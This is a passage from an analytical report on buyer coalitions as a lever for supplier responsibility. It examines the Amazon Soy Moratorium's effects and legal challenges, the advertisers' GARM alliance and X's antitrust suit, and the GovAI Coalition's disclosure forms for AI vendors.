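In May 2006 the environmental group Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation in the Amazon. Soy is used as chicken feed, so the campaign could also target well-known restaurants and shops. McDonald's and Wal-Mart decided to stop using soy from cleared Amazon forest (University of Wisconsin-Madison, *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon*, 2015). Their decision put pressure on the traders.

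*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how, that July, two trade associations whose members handled 90% of the trade in Amazon soy announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. They renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they made it indefinite.

### How the traders found and excluded farms

A farm originally broke the rule if it grew soy on Amazon land cleared after 24 July 2006. The traders later moved this cut-off date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code, the law that sets how much forest landowners must keep. The change allowed soy on land cleared between the two dates, but the rule was still simple enough to check by satellite.

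A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation, so it did not have to rely on farmers' reports. It then used a government register of rural properties to identify whose land was involved, visited some farms and drew up a list of violators. Traders had to consult the list before buying. The group also published reports on its findings.

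The group looked only at municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, and only at cleared patches larger than 25 hectares, so smaller clearings could escape notice. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the group said the monitored area was equivalent to 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season.

In the compliance condition, the chance of detection, d, was high for large fields because of satellites. The traders' market share kept r low, because a farmer refused by one trader could not easily sell the same beans to another. AI buyers may find it hard to match that share. Heilmayr and colleagues report that the working group found only 64,316 hectares of soy planted in violation, or 1.4% of all soy grown in the Amazon.

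### Where farmers planted new soy

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%, even though soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares. Farmers were planting on pasture and other land that was already clear.

The moratorium did not apply to the Cerrado, a neighbouring region of savanna and woodland. Each year from 2007 to 2013, 11% to 23% of soy expansion there replaced native vegetation. In the part of the Cerrado where farming was growing fastest, the share over the whole period was nearly 40%.

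These figures suggest that the moratorium changed where farmers planted soy, but they do not measure how much forest it saved. A rancher could clear forest for cattle while a soy farmer took over the rancher's old pasture, and the new soy field would not count as deforestation. The law also protects the Cerrado less than the Amazon, which could explain part of the difference between them.

### How much forest the moratorium saved

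Yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012. Over the same period, the government created reserves, raised penalties and restricted credit to farmers who broke forest rules, so the moratorium caused at most part of the decline. Heilmayr and colleagues tried to estimate the moratorium's share with a triple difference, the method Bossavie and colleagues used for wages in Bangladesh.

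Researchers placed points every two kilometres across the farming frontier and used satellite data to record whether and when each one lost its forest between 2002 and 2016. The moratorium should have made a difference only in the Amazon, only after 2006 and mainly on land suitable for soy. Within the Amazon, the yearly deforestation rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on such land than on other land. Falling soy prices would also have affected the Cerrado, which the moratorium did not cover and where the equivalent figure was 0.42 points. After adjusting for other factors, the difference between the two regions was 0.66 points (uncertainty range 0.34 to 0.98).

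Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that the moratorium cut deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by 35%, give or take 16 percentage points. This saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, with a range of 9,000 to 27,000. The moratorium accounted for about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on this land.

A government policy that affected soy land in the Amazon but not in the Cerrado could still distort the estimate. To reduce this risk, the main comparison used only the part of the Cerrado that shares state governments and several forest policies with the Amazon. Deforestation had also followed similar trends in the two regions before 2006. The evidence is therefore much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, though weaker than a randomised trial.

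The moratorium nominally covered the whole Amazon, but its effect depended on whether anyone could detect a breach and trace it to a farm.

| Soy-suitable Amazon land under the moratorium | Change in yearly deforestation rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor on the property register | −0.16 (not significant) |
| On the register only | −1.15 |
| Monitored only | −1.14 |
| Monitored and on the register | −1.53 |

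Registering a property had no significant effect where the moratorium did not apply. Farmers who planned to comply may have registered sooner than others, which may explain part of the difference in the table. But the pattern matches the compliance condition's prediction. The government also supplied the traders' deforestation data and property register, which saved them much of the cost of building a system that all sides would trust.

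### A study that found no effect

Brazil's soy growers' association, Aprosoja, relies on a study by the economist Cristiano Oliveira and the lawyer Eduardo Gaban that reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (Barros, 2026), they found that the moratorium's effect on deforestation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they credit government policy with the decline. They also argue that soy expansion directly caused only 2.4% of clearing in the Amazon, so a policy aimed at soy could not have protected the forest as a whole.

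Oliveira and Gaban measured total deforestation, most of which was not caused by soy, so a real effect on soy land could be too small for them to detect. They also left out the municipalities that the government had singled out for high deforestation, because they thought it impossible to separate the moratorium's effect from that of the government's policy there. This removed many of the places where the moratorium could have saved the most forest. Heilmayr and colleagues tested whether the government's list explained their result and found that it did not.

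The 2.4% figure is also weaker evidence against the moratorium than it looks, because a successful moratorium would keep soy's share of clearing low. The rule also banned soy from pasture cleared after the cut-off date, so ranchers had less reason to clear forest in the hope of later selling the land to soy farmers. The moratorium could therefore have prevented some clearing that nobody would have recorded as caused by soy.

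### Clearing for other crops and in other regions

Traders checked only the land where soy grew, so a farmer could clear another part of the farm for cattle and keep selling soy. In the state of Mato Grosso, Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking its rules.

Heilmayr and colleagues looked for signs that the moratorium had moved deforestation rather than reduced it. Soy farms in the Amazon did not clear significantly more land for other uses than farms in the Cerrado did. Deforestation did not rise relative to the Cerrado in parts of the Amazon that the working group did not monitor. It also did not rise on soy-suitable land in the Cerrado near the boundary compared with land further away.

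These tests make it unlikely that nearby clearing cancelled out the benefit. They can't rule out effects farther away, such as more soy planted in another country, and Heilmayr and colleagues make no claim about deforestation worldwide.

### The farmers' objection

Under the Forest Code, landowners in the Amazon must preserve 80% of their land and may clear the other 20%. The moratorium penalised them for growing soy on land they had cleared since 2008, even where the Code allowed the clearing. Farmers complained that a group of mostly foreign companies had overruled a law passed by Brazil's parliament. Aprosoja's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the agreement trampled the Forest Code. A lawyer for the national farming confederation called it a "classic cartel", in which companies coordinated their purchases to control prices.

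Defenders reply that the law limits what farmers may do with their land but does not oblige anyone to buy their crops. Tiago Reis of the environmental group WWF-Brasil told Barros that the traders had cooperated to limit deforestation, not to exclude competitors. Soy production in the Amazon still grew under the agreement, from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, an environmental school at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

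Most of the clearing that the moratorium discouraged was probably illegal. Gibbs and colleagues found that only 2% of the soy farms they mapped in Mato Grosso had kept as much forest as the law required. But they also estimated that farmers could legally clear up to 2 million hectares of Amazon forest suitable for soy. Owners of this land did lose something the law allowed them. The agreement covered 90% of the trade, which made it effective but also left these owners with few other buyers, making their complaint more serious.

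It is less clear that the agreement lowered prices. Oliveira and Gaban found that farmers in affected areas received less for their soy, but their data came from 1,091 farmers who volunteered and reported their own prices. Greenpeace attributes such differences to transport routes and weather.

### Taxes, the competition case and the traders' exit

Mato Grosso, which grew 85% of the Amazon's soy at the time of the 2015 study, passed a law in 2024 against companies that took part in the moratorium. The Brazilian Supreme Court decision *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (STF, 2025) includes the challengers' summary of the law. They said the law denied tax incentives and public land to agricultural companies whose purchasing policies sought to avoid products from recently deforested areas. On this reading, a trader that refused such soy without joining any agreement would also have lost the benefits.

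The case went to Justice Flávio Dino, who suspended the law in December 2024. One of his reasons was that the state was using taxes as a punishment (Toffoli, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*). In April 2025 Dino partly reversed his decision and allowed the tax provision to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Justice Fachin's (2025) vote in the same case.

Meanwhile, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, was examining the cartel allegation. In September 2025 it suspended the moratorium on the grounds that the agreement might be anticompetitive. In November Dino froze all cases about the moratorium, including CADE's, so that the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

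The major traders withdrew in January 2026, the month the tax provision took effect. Barros reports that ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing state incentives worth billions of reais. The competition case may also have worried them, but it was on hold by then, so the tax provision was probably the main reason. A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than competitors that left, a strong form of the free-riding problem.

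European buyers expressed concern about the withdrawal, but Brazil's largest soy customer is China. The original pressure from restaurants and retailers evidently no longer outweighed the taxes. If a government saw the requirements of a coalition of AI buyers as a threat to the country's AI industry, it could retaliate in a similar way, for example by withdrawing the buyers' subsidies or public contracts.

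### The Supreme Court's ruling and the current position

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium did not violate the constitution and ended the court and administrative cases against it. It also upheld the parts of state laws in Mato Grosso and Rondônia that restrict tax incentives and land grants. *STF valida moratória da soja* (Macia, 2026) quotes Dino's reasoning that companies can choose which soy they buy and governments can choose which companies they support. Fachin, the court's president, disagreed about the state laws and argued that taxes should not penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

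Three other justices thought CADE should decide whether the agreement was lawful. The court ended the case before CADE reached a final decision on the cartel allegation. The ruling is therefore a limited precedent for a buyers' coalition even in Brazil, and it does not affect American law, under which a group boycott can be illegal.

The traders may legally revive the moratorium, but they would risk losing their tax benefits again. Their association, ABIOVE, welcomed the ruling but referred to the agreement in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any new agreement that imposed the same restrictions. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned.

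It is too early to measure how the moratorium's end has affected the forest. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that a July article in *Science* projected 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years. Researchers from WWF-Brasil and Greenpeace, which both defended the agreement in court, helped write the *Science* article. When the court ruled in August, deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was at its lowest level in a decade.

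## The Global Alliance for Responsible Media: advertisers against online platforms

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) was a group of large advertisers that set common standards for harmful content on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. It is the closest precedent in technology for a coalition of AI buyers, because big customers were trying to influence a few powerful companies. Like the soy traders in Brazil, its members were accused of running a cartel. The organisers closed it in August 2024, days after X (formerly Twitter) sued them. No court has found that the alliance broke the law.

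### Common definitions and separate decisions

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association based in Belgium, launched the alliance in June 2019, three months after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on worshippers live on Facebook. The alliance was meant to develop common standards that would keep advertisements from appearing alongside harmful content, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Members were also supposed to avoid rewarding such content financially, according to heise's *US court dismisses X's antitrust lawsuit over alleged ad boycott*. Advertising agencies and the main platforms also joined, so the suppliers helped write the standards.

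Each platform defined hate speech and graphic violence differently, so companies that advertised on several struggled to compare the platforms' records. In 2020 the alliance published shared definitions for 11 categories of content, including terrorism, hate speech and illegal drugs. It added misinformation in 2022. For each category it described a "floor", meaning content that no advertisement should support, and three levels of risk for less harmful material. The floor included videos promoting terrorism, while a news report about an attack might be low risk. A bank might advertise beside that report, but a toy maker could choose not to.

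From 2021 the alliance also published reports that set the platforms' figures side by side. The platforms themselves supplied the figures, which covered how much harmful content users saw, how often advertisements appeared next to it and how well each platform enforced its rules. Some platforms also accepted outside audits of their controls over where advertisements appear, and YouTube passed one in 2021.

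The alliance had no formal power over its members' spending. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that the federation has always maintained that members were free to reject the standards. The alliance's leader, Rob Rakowitz, told one advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member", in an email that the technology blog Techdirt found among X's own exhibits. On this account, which X disputes, the alliance worked much like the oil companies' tanker reports, in that members shared information but made their own decisions.

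### Whether harm fell

In September 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to use common definitions, report comparable figures and give advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared. Two months earlier, over a thousand companies had stopped advertising on Facebook in a separate campaign by civil rights groups. Facebook's revenue kept growing, because it also sold advertisements to millions of small businesses. Bad publicity and the prospect of regulation therefore probably did more than lost sales to persuade Facebook to agree.

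The federation reported that the share of advertisements appearing on illegal or harmful content fell from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. Users also seem to have seen less of this content. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up about 0.1% of the content people viewed in late 2020 and about 0.02% a year later. On YouTube, videos that broke the rules accounted for about 0.7% of views in late 2017 and under 0.2% in late 2020.

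All these figures come from the companies and the federation, which had an interest in showing progress. YouTube's figures also start well before the alliance existed. Detection software was improving throughout this period, and European governments were threatening platforms with fines. Without a comparison group such as the Cerrado in the soy moratorium study, there is no way to tell how much of the decline the alliance caused.

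The federation's figure also measures risk to advertisers more than risk to the public. A platform can improve the figure by removing the advertisement from a violent video and leaving the video up. This protects the advertiser, and the video's maker loses some income, but viewers still see the violence.

### The congressional report, the lawsuit and the closure

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed many of its staff. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the alliance of coordinating companies and agencies to cut off money from platforms, podcasts and news outlets they disliked. The committee specifically accused the alliance of colluding to reduce Twitter's revenue after Musk took over.

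X sued the federation and several advertisers in Texas on 6 August 2024. It asked for treble damages, three times the loss it could prove (Gibson Dunn, *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*). According to Smith's *Advertisers Thought X's Lawsuit Was Dead* (2026), X alleges that at least 18 members stopped buying advertisements in November and December 2022, and that dozens more made large cuts in 2023, many of over 70%. X puts its losses in the billions of dollars.

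The federation closed the alliance within days, saying that the allegations had drained the resources of a small non-profit project. This kind of lawsuit is especially frightening for members of a group because American antitrust law can make each defendant liable for all the trebled damages, however little it bought from the plaintiff. Several members settled early, and X dropped its claims against the consumer goods company Unilever in October 2024.

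The two sides disagree about what the alliance asked its members to do. The table compares the account in X Corp.'s *Plaintiff X Corporation’s Response to Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025) with the defence described in MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit* and Scarcella's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*.

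| Evidence | X's account | Advertisers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of membership | Members agreed to cut spending on platforms that broke the standards, and expected one another to do so | No rule required or called for a boycott |
| Email from Ørsted, a Danish energy company | Ørsted wrote that it had stopped paid advertising on Twitter "based on your recommendations" | The same email called the platform unsafe because Musk had fired so many people |
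| Spending cuts in late 2022 | Companies acted together, against their own commercial interests | Each company worried about its brand after the dismissals and chose other platforms |

Ørsted's email counts against the defence, although Rakowitz denied recommending that the company stop advertising. However, one company's email is weak evidence of why the others left, and many of them could have decided separately to leave after the same news. The case never went to trial, which might have settled why they left.

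If X's figures are right, its advertisers put far more pressure on it than most buyers' coalitions put on their suppliers. A company can move its advertising to another platform in days, so m, the share of spending that members can move, was high. X sells advertising space by auction and could resell the space that departing advertisers gave up, but it says its prices plummeted. X still did not give in, and Musk publicly told departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he did not want their money.

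The compliance condition assumes that a supplier cares mainly about profit. An owner with other priorities and plenty of money may accept the loss or attack the coalition instead. X's attack ended the alliance but apparently did not bring advertisers back. MediaPost's *In Space No One Can Hear You Boycott* (2026) reports that advertisers had stopped talking about X and that its advertising revenue had shrunk to a "tiny line item" in the first public accounts since Musk bought the company.

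### When a group boycott is illegal

In the United States, a company may normally refuse to buy from any supplier. But the Sherman Act of 1890 restricts agreements between companies, including group boycotts, in which firms agree not to deal with a particular business. Some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, almost always harm competition, so courts condemn them outright, or *per se*. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

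In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a purchasing cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion outright, reserving that treatment for groups that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. Purchasing cooperatives can lower their members' costs, and they need rules to work.

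*Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is less encouraging for a coalition with good motives. A group of dentists agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted in order to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court did not condemn the agreement outright, because the dentists weren't trying to exclude a competitor, but it found the agreement illegal after only a brief look at its effects. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and that patients would receive worse care. The Court answered that a group of sellers may not decide for its customers which information is good for them.

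A coalition of AI buyers therefore could not defend a boycott just by citing its concern for safety. It would have to show that the agreement didn't harm competition, or that it helped competition enough to make up for the harm. But the dentists were withholding information that their customers wanted, whereas buyers who ask a provider for test results are trying to obtain information, which usually makes competition work better.

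*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a private safety standard, an electrical code that many American states and cities had adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipes, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. A proposal to approve plastic pipes failed there by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. It also recognised that private standards can benefit consumers if they rest on objective expert judgment and if the procedure keeps members with a stake in the outcome from distorting the result. An AI provider that helped write a standard its rivals couldn't meet would invite the same complaint that was made against the steel companies.

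### Antitrust injury and the dismissal

A private company that sues under these laws must also show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that results from harm to competition. *Antitrust Standing Room Only*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, traces the requirement to *Brunswick* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had bought several failing bowling alleys and kept them open. A rival alley owner sued over the profit it would have earned if they had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the rival had lost that profit to competition, which antitrust law exists to protect.

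Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on these grounds on 26 March 2026. At this stage of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Boyle held that X would have no claim even if there had been a boycott. In her words, X's complaint was that its "customers collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted by Tyson Foods' lawyers, Simpson Thacher, 2026). Lost revenue and forced price cuts were not enough to support a claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

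She considered two ways the boycott might have harmed competition. One was by helping a rival platform take over the market. In a 1997 case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a hospital alleged that a larger competitor had agreed to join a health network only if the network excluded the hospital. X, by contrast, did not allege that any rival platform was behind the boycott. Pinterest was a defendant, but X did not say that the other defendants had agreed to favour it.

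The other possibility was that the advertisers had kept X from selling to others. In a 1914 case, retail timber dealers, who stood between wholesalers and the final customers, had circulated a blacklist of wholesalers that sold directly to the public. The alliance, by contrast, did not buy advertising space to resell, and its members didn't stop other companies from advertising on X. If the alliance was an obstacle, Boyle reasoned, the obstacle was the customers' own decision not to buy.

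She dismissed the claims against the federation and the American companies "with prejudice", so X cannot amend them and try again. Her ruling didn't establish whether the advertisers had agreed to boycott X. It also doesn't bind the government, which can enforce the Sherman Act without showing antitrust injury.

### The settlement and the appeal

Although the federation had won, it settled with X on 29 July 2026. In their joint statement, the federation said it had discontinued the alliance and would not revive it or create a similar programme. They also said the agreement "resets the relationship", according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). The undertaking covers only the federation, so other organisations could still set standards for platforms, but they would be taking a risk that the industry's main association had decided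 to avoid.

X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, telling the Fifth Circuit that the case involved "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). *Elon Musk tente de relancer une action en justice contre des annonceurs* reports that X also argues the boycott harmed competition between platforms as well as X itself. With this argument, X is trying to show the harm to the market that Boyle found missing.

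On 12 August the Justice Department and twelve states filed briefs asking the court to reverse the dismissal. The department had already taken a broad view of antitrust law in a 2025 case about news organisations and misinformation, where it argued that the Sherman Act protects "competition in information quality" (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets*, 2025). Sperry and Gilman (2025) point out in *Antitrust and Collusion on Regulating Misinformation* that the department took no position on the facts of that case.

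The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks Boyle confused whether X suffered antitrust injury with whether the boycott reduced competition. In its view, a court considering antitrust injury should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the part that reduced competition. X says a group of buyers with great collective power kept it from competing for their business. If that was illegal, the revenue X lost is antitrust injury. The Institute takes no position on whether the boycott reduced competition, and X could still lose the case on that issue.

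In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, Yun (2026) argues that a boycott need not involve the victim's competitors. When a trade association bargains jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls directly on the partner, as it did on the insurers that wanted X-rays. But the government brought the dentists' case, so it doesn't settle whether a private company in the insurers' position could have claimed damages. Yun says the Fifth Circuit's precedents also support him.

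Mars, CVS, Nestlé and the other advertisers have replied that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. Two Fifth Circuit decisions from January 2026, both summarised in Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026), may help them. In one, the court rejected a pharmacy's claim because the pharmacy showed harm to a competitor but not to consumers. In the other, it ruled for Vizient, a purchasing group for hospitals, partly because nearly 30% of hospitals had left such groups and bought directly from suppliers. A coalition is harder to challenge under antitrust law if its members can leave and its suppliers can reach many other customers. X's appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

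### Conditions on advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, has used its review of mergers to restrict similar cooperation. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom would not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Omnicom may still follow an individual client's instructions, so a company can avoid a website for almost any reason. But Omnicom can't apply a shared blacklist based on political views to all its clients.

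The FTC then went beyond mergers. Its *Dentsu Complaint* (2026), filed in April against another large agency, describes campaigns by outside groups to stop advertisers from funding misinformation or conservative media. A further complaint, filed in June (FTC, 2026), covers much of the same material. Private companies have brought similar cases, including one listed by Law360 in which the video platform Rumble accused the agency GroupM and others of boycotting it.

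The government has not won all of these disputes. Its investigation of Media Matters, a group that criticised X and conservative broadcasters, has fared poorly in court, according to the Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers*. Most of the disputes also centre on political speech. Requiring AI providers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons has little to do with political opinions, but a standard for bias or misinformation in a model's answers would be much closer to what the FTC has been attacking.

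### European rules on common standards

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors give buyers clearer instructions. They allow companies to agree on "sustainability standards", which can cover human rights and working conditions as well as the environment. The Commission is unlikely to object to a standard that meets all of the following conditions:

- Any interested competitor can take part in an open process for developing it.
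- Companies that do not want to adopt it can stay out.
- Participants may hold themselves to stricter standards.
- They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Companies that did not help develop it can adopt it later.
- It does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants' combined share of each affected market is at most 20%.

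The federation has said that its members account for about 90% of the world's spending on marketing. A coalition close to that size would have to rely on its effects on price and quality. An agreement that fails these conditions may still be legal, but the companies would need to analyse its effects in more detail.

The guidelines also allow competitors to share a database of suppliers with good or bad records, as long as nobody has to buy from the good ones or avoid the bad ones. This gives some support to an arrangement like the tanker reports. Agreements that restrict competition can still be legal if their benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers of the products concerned. Benefits to the wider public count only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with those consumers. This could be a problem for a coalition trying to protect people who may not use the product.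 The Commission did not write the guidelines with AI in mind, and it is uncertain whether tests for dangerous abilities would count as sustainability.

### Whether customers should be free to demand safety together

One argument for allowing such coordination is that each customer may already act alone. If Lego may refuse to advertise beside violent videos, it seems odd that Lego and Mars should break the law by agreeing on what counts as violent. A supplier also saves money when its customers use the same definitions. Customers may each be too weak to influence a very large platform alone, and each has reason to leave the effort to others. The Cato Institute supported Boyle's ruling partly because X had shown no harm to consumers and almost no evidence that anyone benefited improperly.

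On the other side, companies that control most of the spending in a market can impose their views on a supplier, and on everyone who uses it, without answering to voters. The same meetings at which buyers discuss safety could also help them force down prices or punish a website for its politics. The product may change or disappear for smaller customers who liked it as it was. One reason competition law lets buyers decide separately is that a mistake by one of them then does less damage.

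These objections are strong against a secret promise to stop buying from a named supplier, but much weaker against published definitions that each company may use or ignore, which is what the federation says its alliance provided. Requirements with an automatic penalty fall between the two. Such penalties made the Bangladesh programmes effective, so the features that put pressure on suppliers are also likely to increase the legal risk.

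The constitutional right to free speech protects some boycotts. In *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white-owned shops to demand civil rights. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), it gave no such protection to lawyers who refused to take cases until the government paid them more. Advertisers that boycott a platform to protect their brands have a commercial interest, as the lawyers did, but they may also be expressing a view about what they will support. Boyle didn't need to decide how far free speech protects advertisers, because X's claim had already failed.

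## Existing coalitions of AI buyers

Public agencies, banks, universities and hospitals have formed groups that put common questions to AI suppliers. Members share information, but each decides alone whether to buy, which makes these groups more like the oil companies that share tanker reports than like the Bangladesh Accord. The GovAI Coalition, whose members are mostly American public agencies, offers the best evidence because researchers have studied what suppliers told it.

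### How the GovAI Coalition works

The city of San José, California, proposed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, after companies hesitated to tell it how their products handled privacy and data. Staff in other agencies had the same complaint, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting that November. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had over 900 agencies and more than 3,000 individual members by April 2026. The agencies listed in the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* range from New York City and the state of Colorado to a cemetery district and a mosquito control district in California.

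Only government agencies may vote for the coalition's board or sit on it, and an agency needs its leadership's formal approval to vote. Vendors may join and attend general meetings, but they stay out of procurement activities because taking part could disqualify them from later contracts. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) describes weekly meetings that anyone can attend. Vendors may not advertise there and mostly listen, but some comment on proposed requirements or correct mistakes about the technology. Vendors have less influence in the coalition than the platforms had in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media.

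The GovAI Coalition's main tool is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a vendor answers about its product. The questions cover the system's purpose, its training and test data, its performance, its biases and the conditions in which it works badly. Vendors must also say whether they obtained their training data legally and whether anyone independent has studied the system's accuracy or bias.

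Agencies can attach the GovAI Coalition's model contract terms, the Vendor Agreement, to a purchase. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions on subjects including performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. A vendor that signs must complete a FactSheet and keep it up to date, so an outdated FactSheet would be a breach of contract. But each agency decides whether to use the terms and how to adapt them.

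Vendors can also submit their FactSheets to a shared registry, where agencies can compare products and report their experience with them. On its registration form, the GovAI Coalition asks companies to pledge to follow its responsible AI practices and to share information proactively. As with the tanker database, many buyers can use one report, but here vendors write the FactSheets on their own products.

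An agency may reject a vendor that refuses to answer, and the vendor will not appear in the registry. The coalition's guide does not provide for joint suspensions like the Alliance's in Bangladesh.

### Whether pooled purchasing gives small agencies leverage

Sharma and Adler argue that agencies too small to influence AI vendors alone can do so together. American state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice the federal government's $586 billion. Agencies that had struggled to get FactSheets on their own had more success once they asked as a group.

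Vendors benefit too, because one set of requirements saves them from answering a different questionnaire for every city. Being listed in the registry is also an unofficial qualification that helps them win contracts. Chemical distributors accepted a single strict audit for similar reasons. Sharma and Adler hope companies will eventually apply the same practices to their private customers.

They also doubt parts of their own case. A handful of large companies dominate AI, and a company with technology that everyone wants may have more bargaining power than even a large group of cities. Vendors may welcome a standard that saves them paperwork but resist one that is strict or expensive. If so, the coalition's early success in getting forms completed is little evidence that it could get a vendor to change its product.

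The $1.3 trillion also greatly overstates the coalition's weight, because it covers everything from road repairs to school buses. Sharma and Adler cite an estimate that worldwide revenue from "smart city" AI was $693 million in 2023, about 0.05% of that sum, and a forecast of $6.5 billion for 2032. In the compliance condition, S counts only what members spend with the supplier in question. Members have not pooled even that amount, because each agency controls its own budget.

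Cooperative purchasing, in which one agency negotiates a contract that others can also use, comes closer to buying as a group. Members of the GovAI Coalition had submitted over 100 such contracts by August 2025, according to the coalition's slides. The coalition has also opened an online hub for contract templates and cooperative agreements. If these contracts included demanding safety terms, vendors would have an incentive to accept them, because accepting the terms once would let a vendor sell to many agencies.

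Free-riding has not been much of a problem so far. Agencies outside the coalition may copy its templates, but this leaves members no worse off. Free-riding could become a problem if members had to refuse a product they wanted.

### What vendors disclosed

In March 2024 the coalition set a goal of 200 FactSheets in its registry within a year. In October 2025, seven months after the deadline, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues found 39 completed forms to study for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). The coalition did better at collecting examples of AI use from its own members, which required nothing from vendors. It wanted 45 examples by March 2025 and reported over 50 that August. The registry may understate how often agencies use the FactSheet, since vendors can also give it directly to customers. Kuehnert and colleagues say that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used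 the FactSheet.

Two of the researchers scored the 39 forms on a three-point scale for openness about public-sector AI, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 receiving the top score. They did worse at describing their training data, with 22 receiving the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another wrote only that it had used tens of thousands of images.

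Twenty-one of the 39 vendors gave no performance results. Most of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others gave a number without describing the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors reported results on a public test dataset, so an agency could not compare two products or repeat a test. Many left the question about their responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or said the work was still in progress.

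The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful. Many agencies lack the staff to do this. An official who bought software for a city of about 20,000 people told the researchers that it didn't matter how the program worked, only whether it solved the problem. Agencies often rely on general information-security certificates, from which they learn little about how a model behaves.

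Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors often treated the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable list. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain whatever they told a government. Even an honest vendor therefore has reasons to describe its product's benefits in detail and its weaknesses vaguely.

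The FactSheet was still of some use. One vendor said that sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments, and agency staff used weak answers as a starting point for further questions. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form in this way, alongside trials and independent audits, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. But they did not measure whether agencies that used FactSheets bought safer products.

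### A change of legal form

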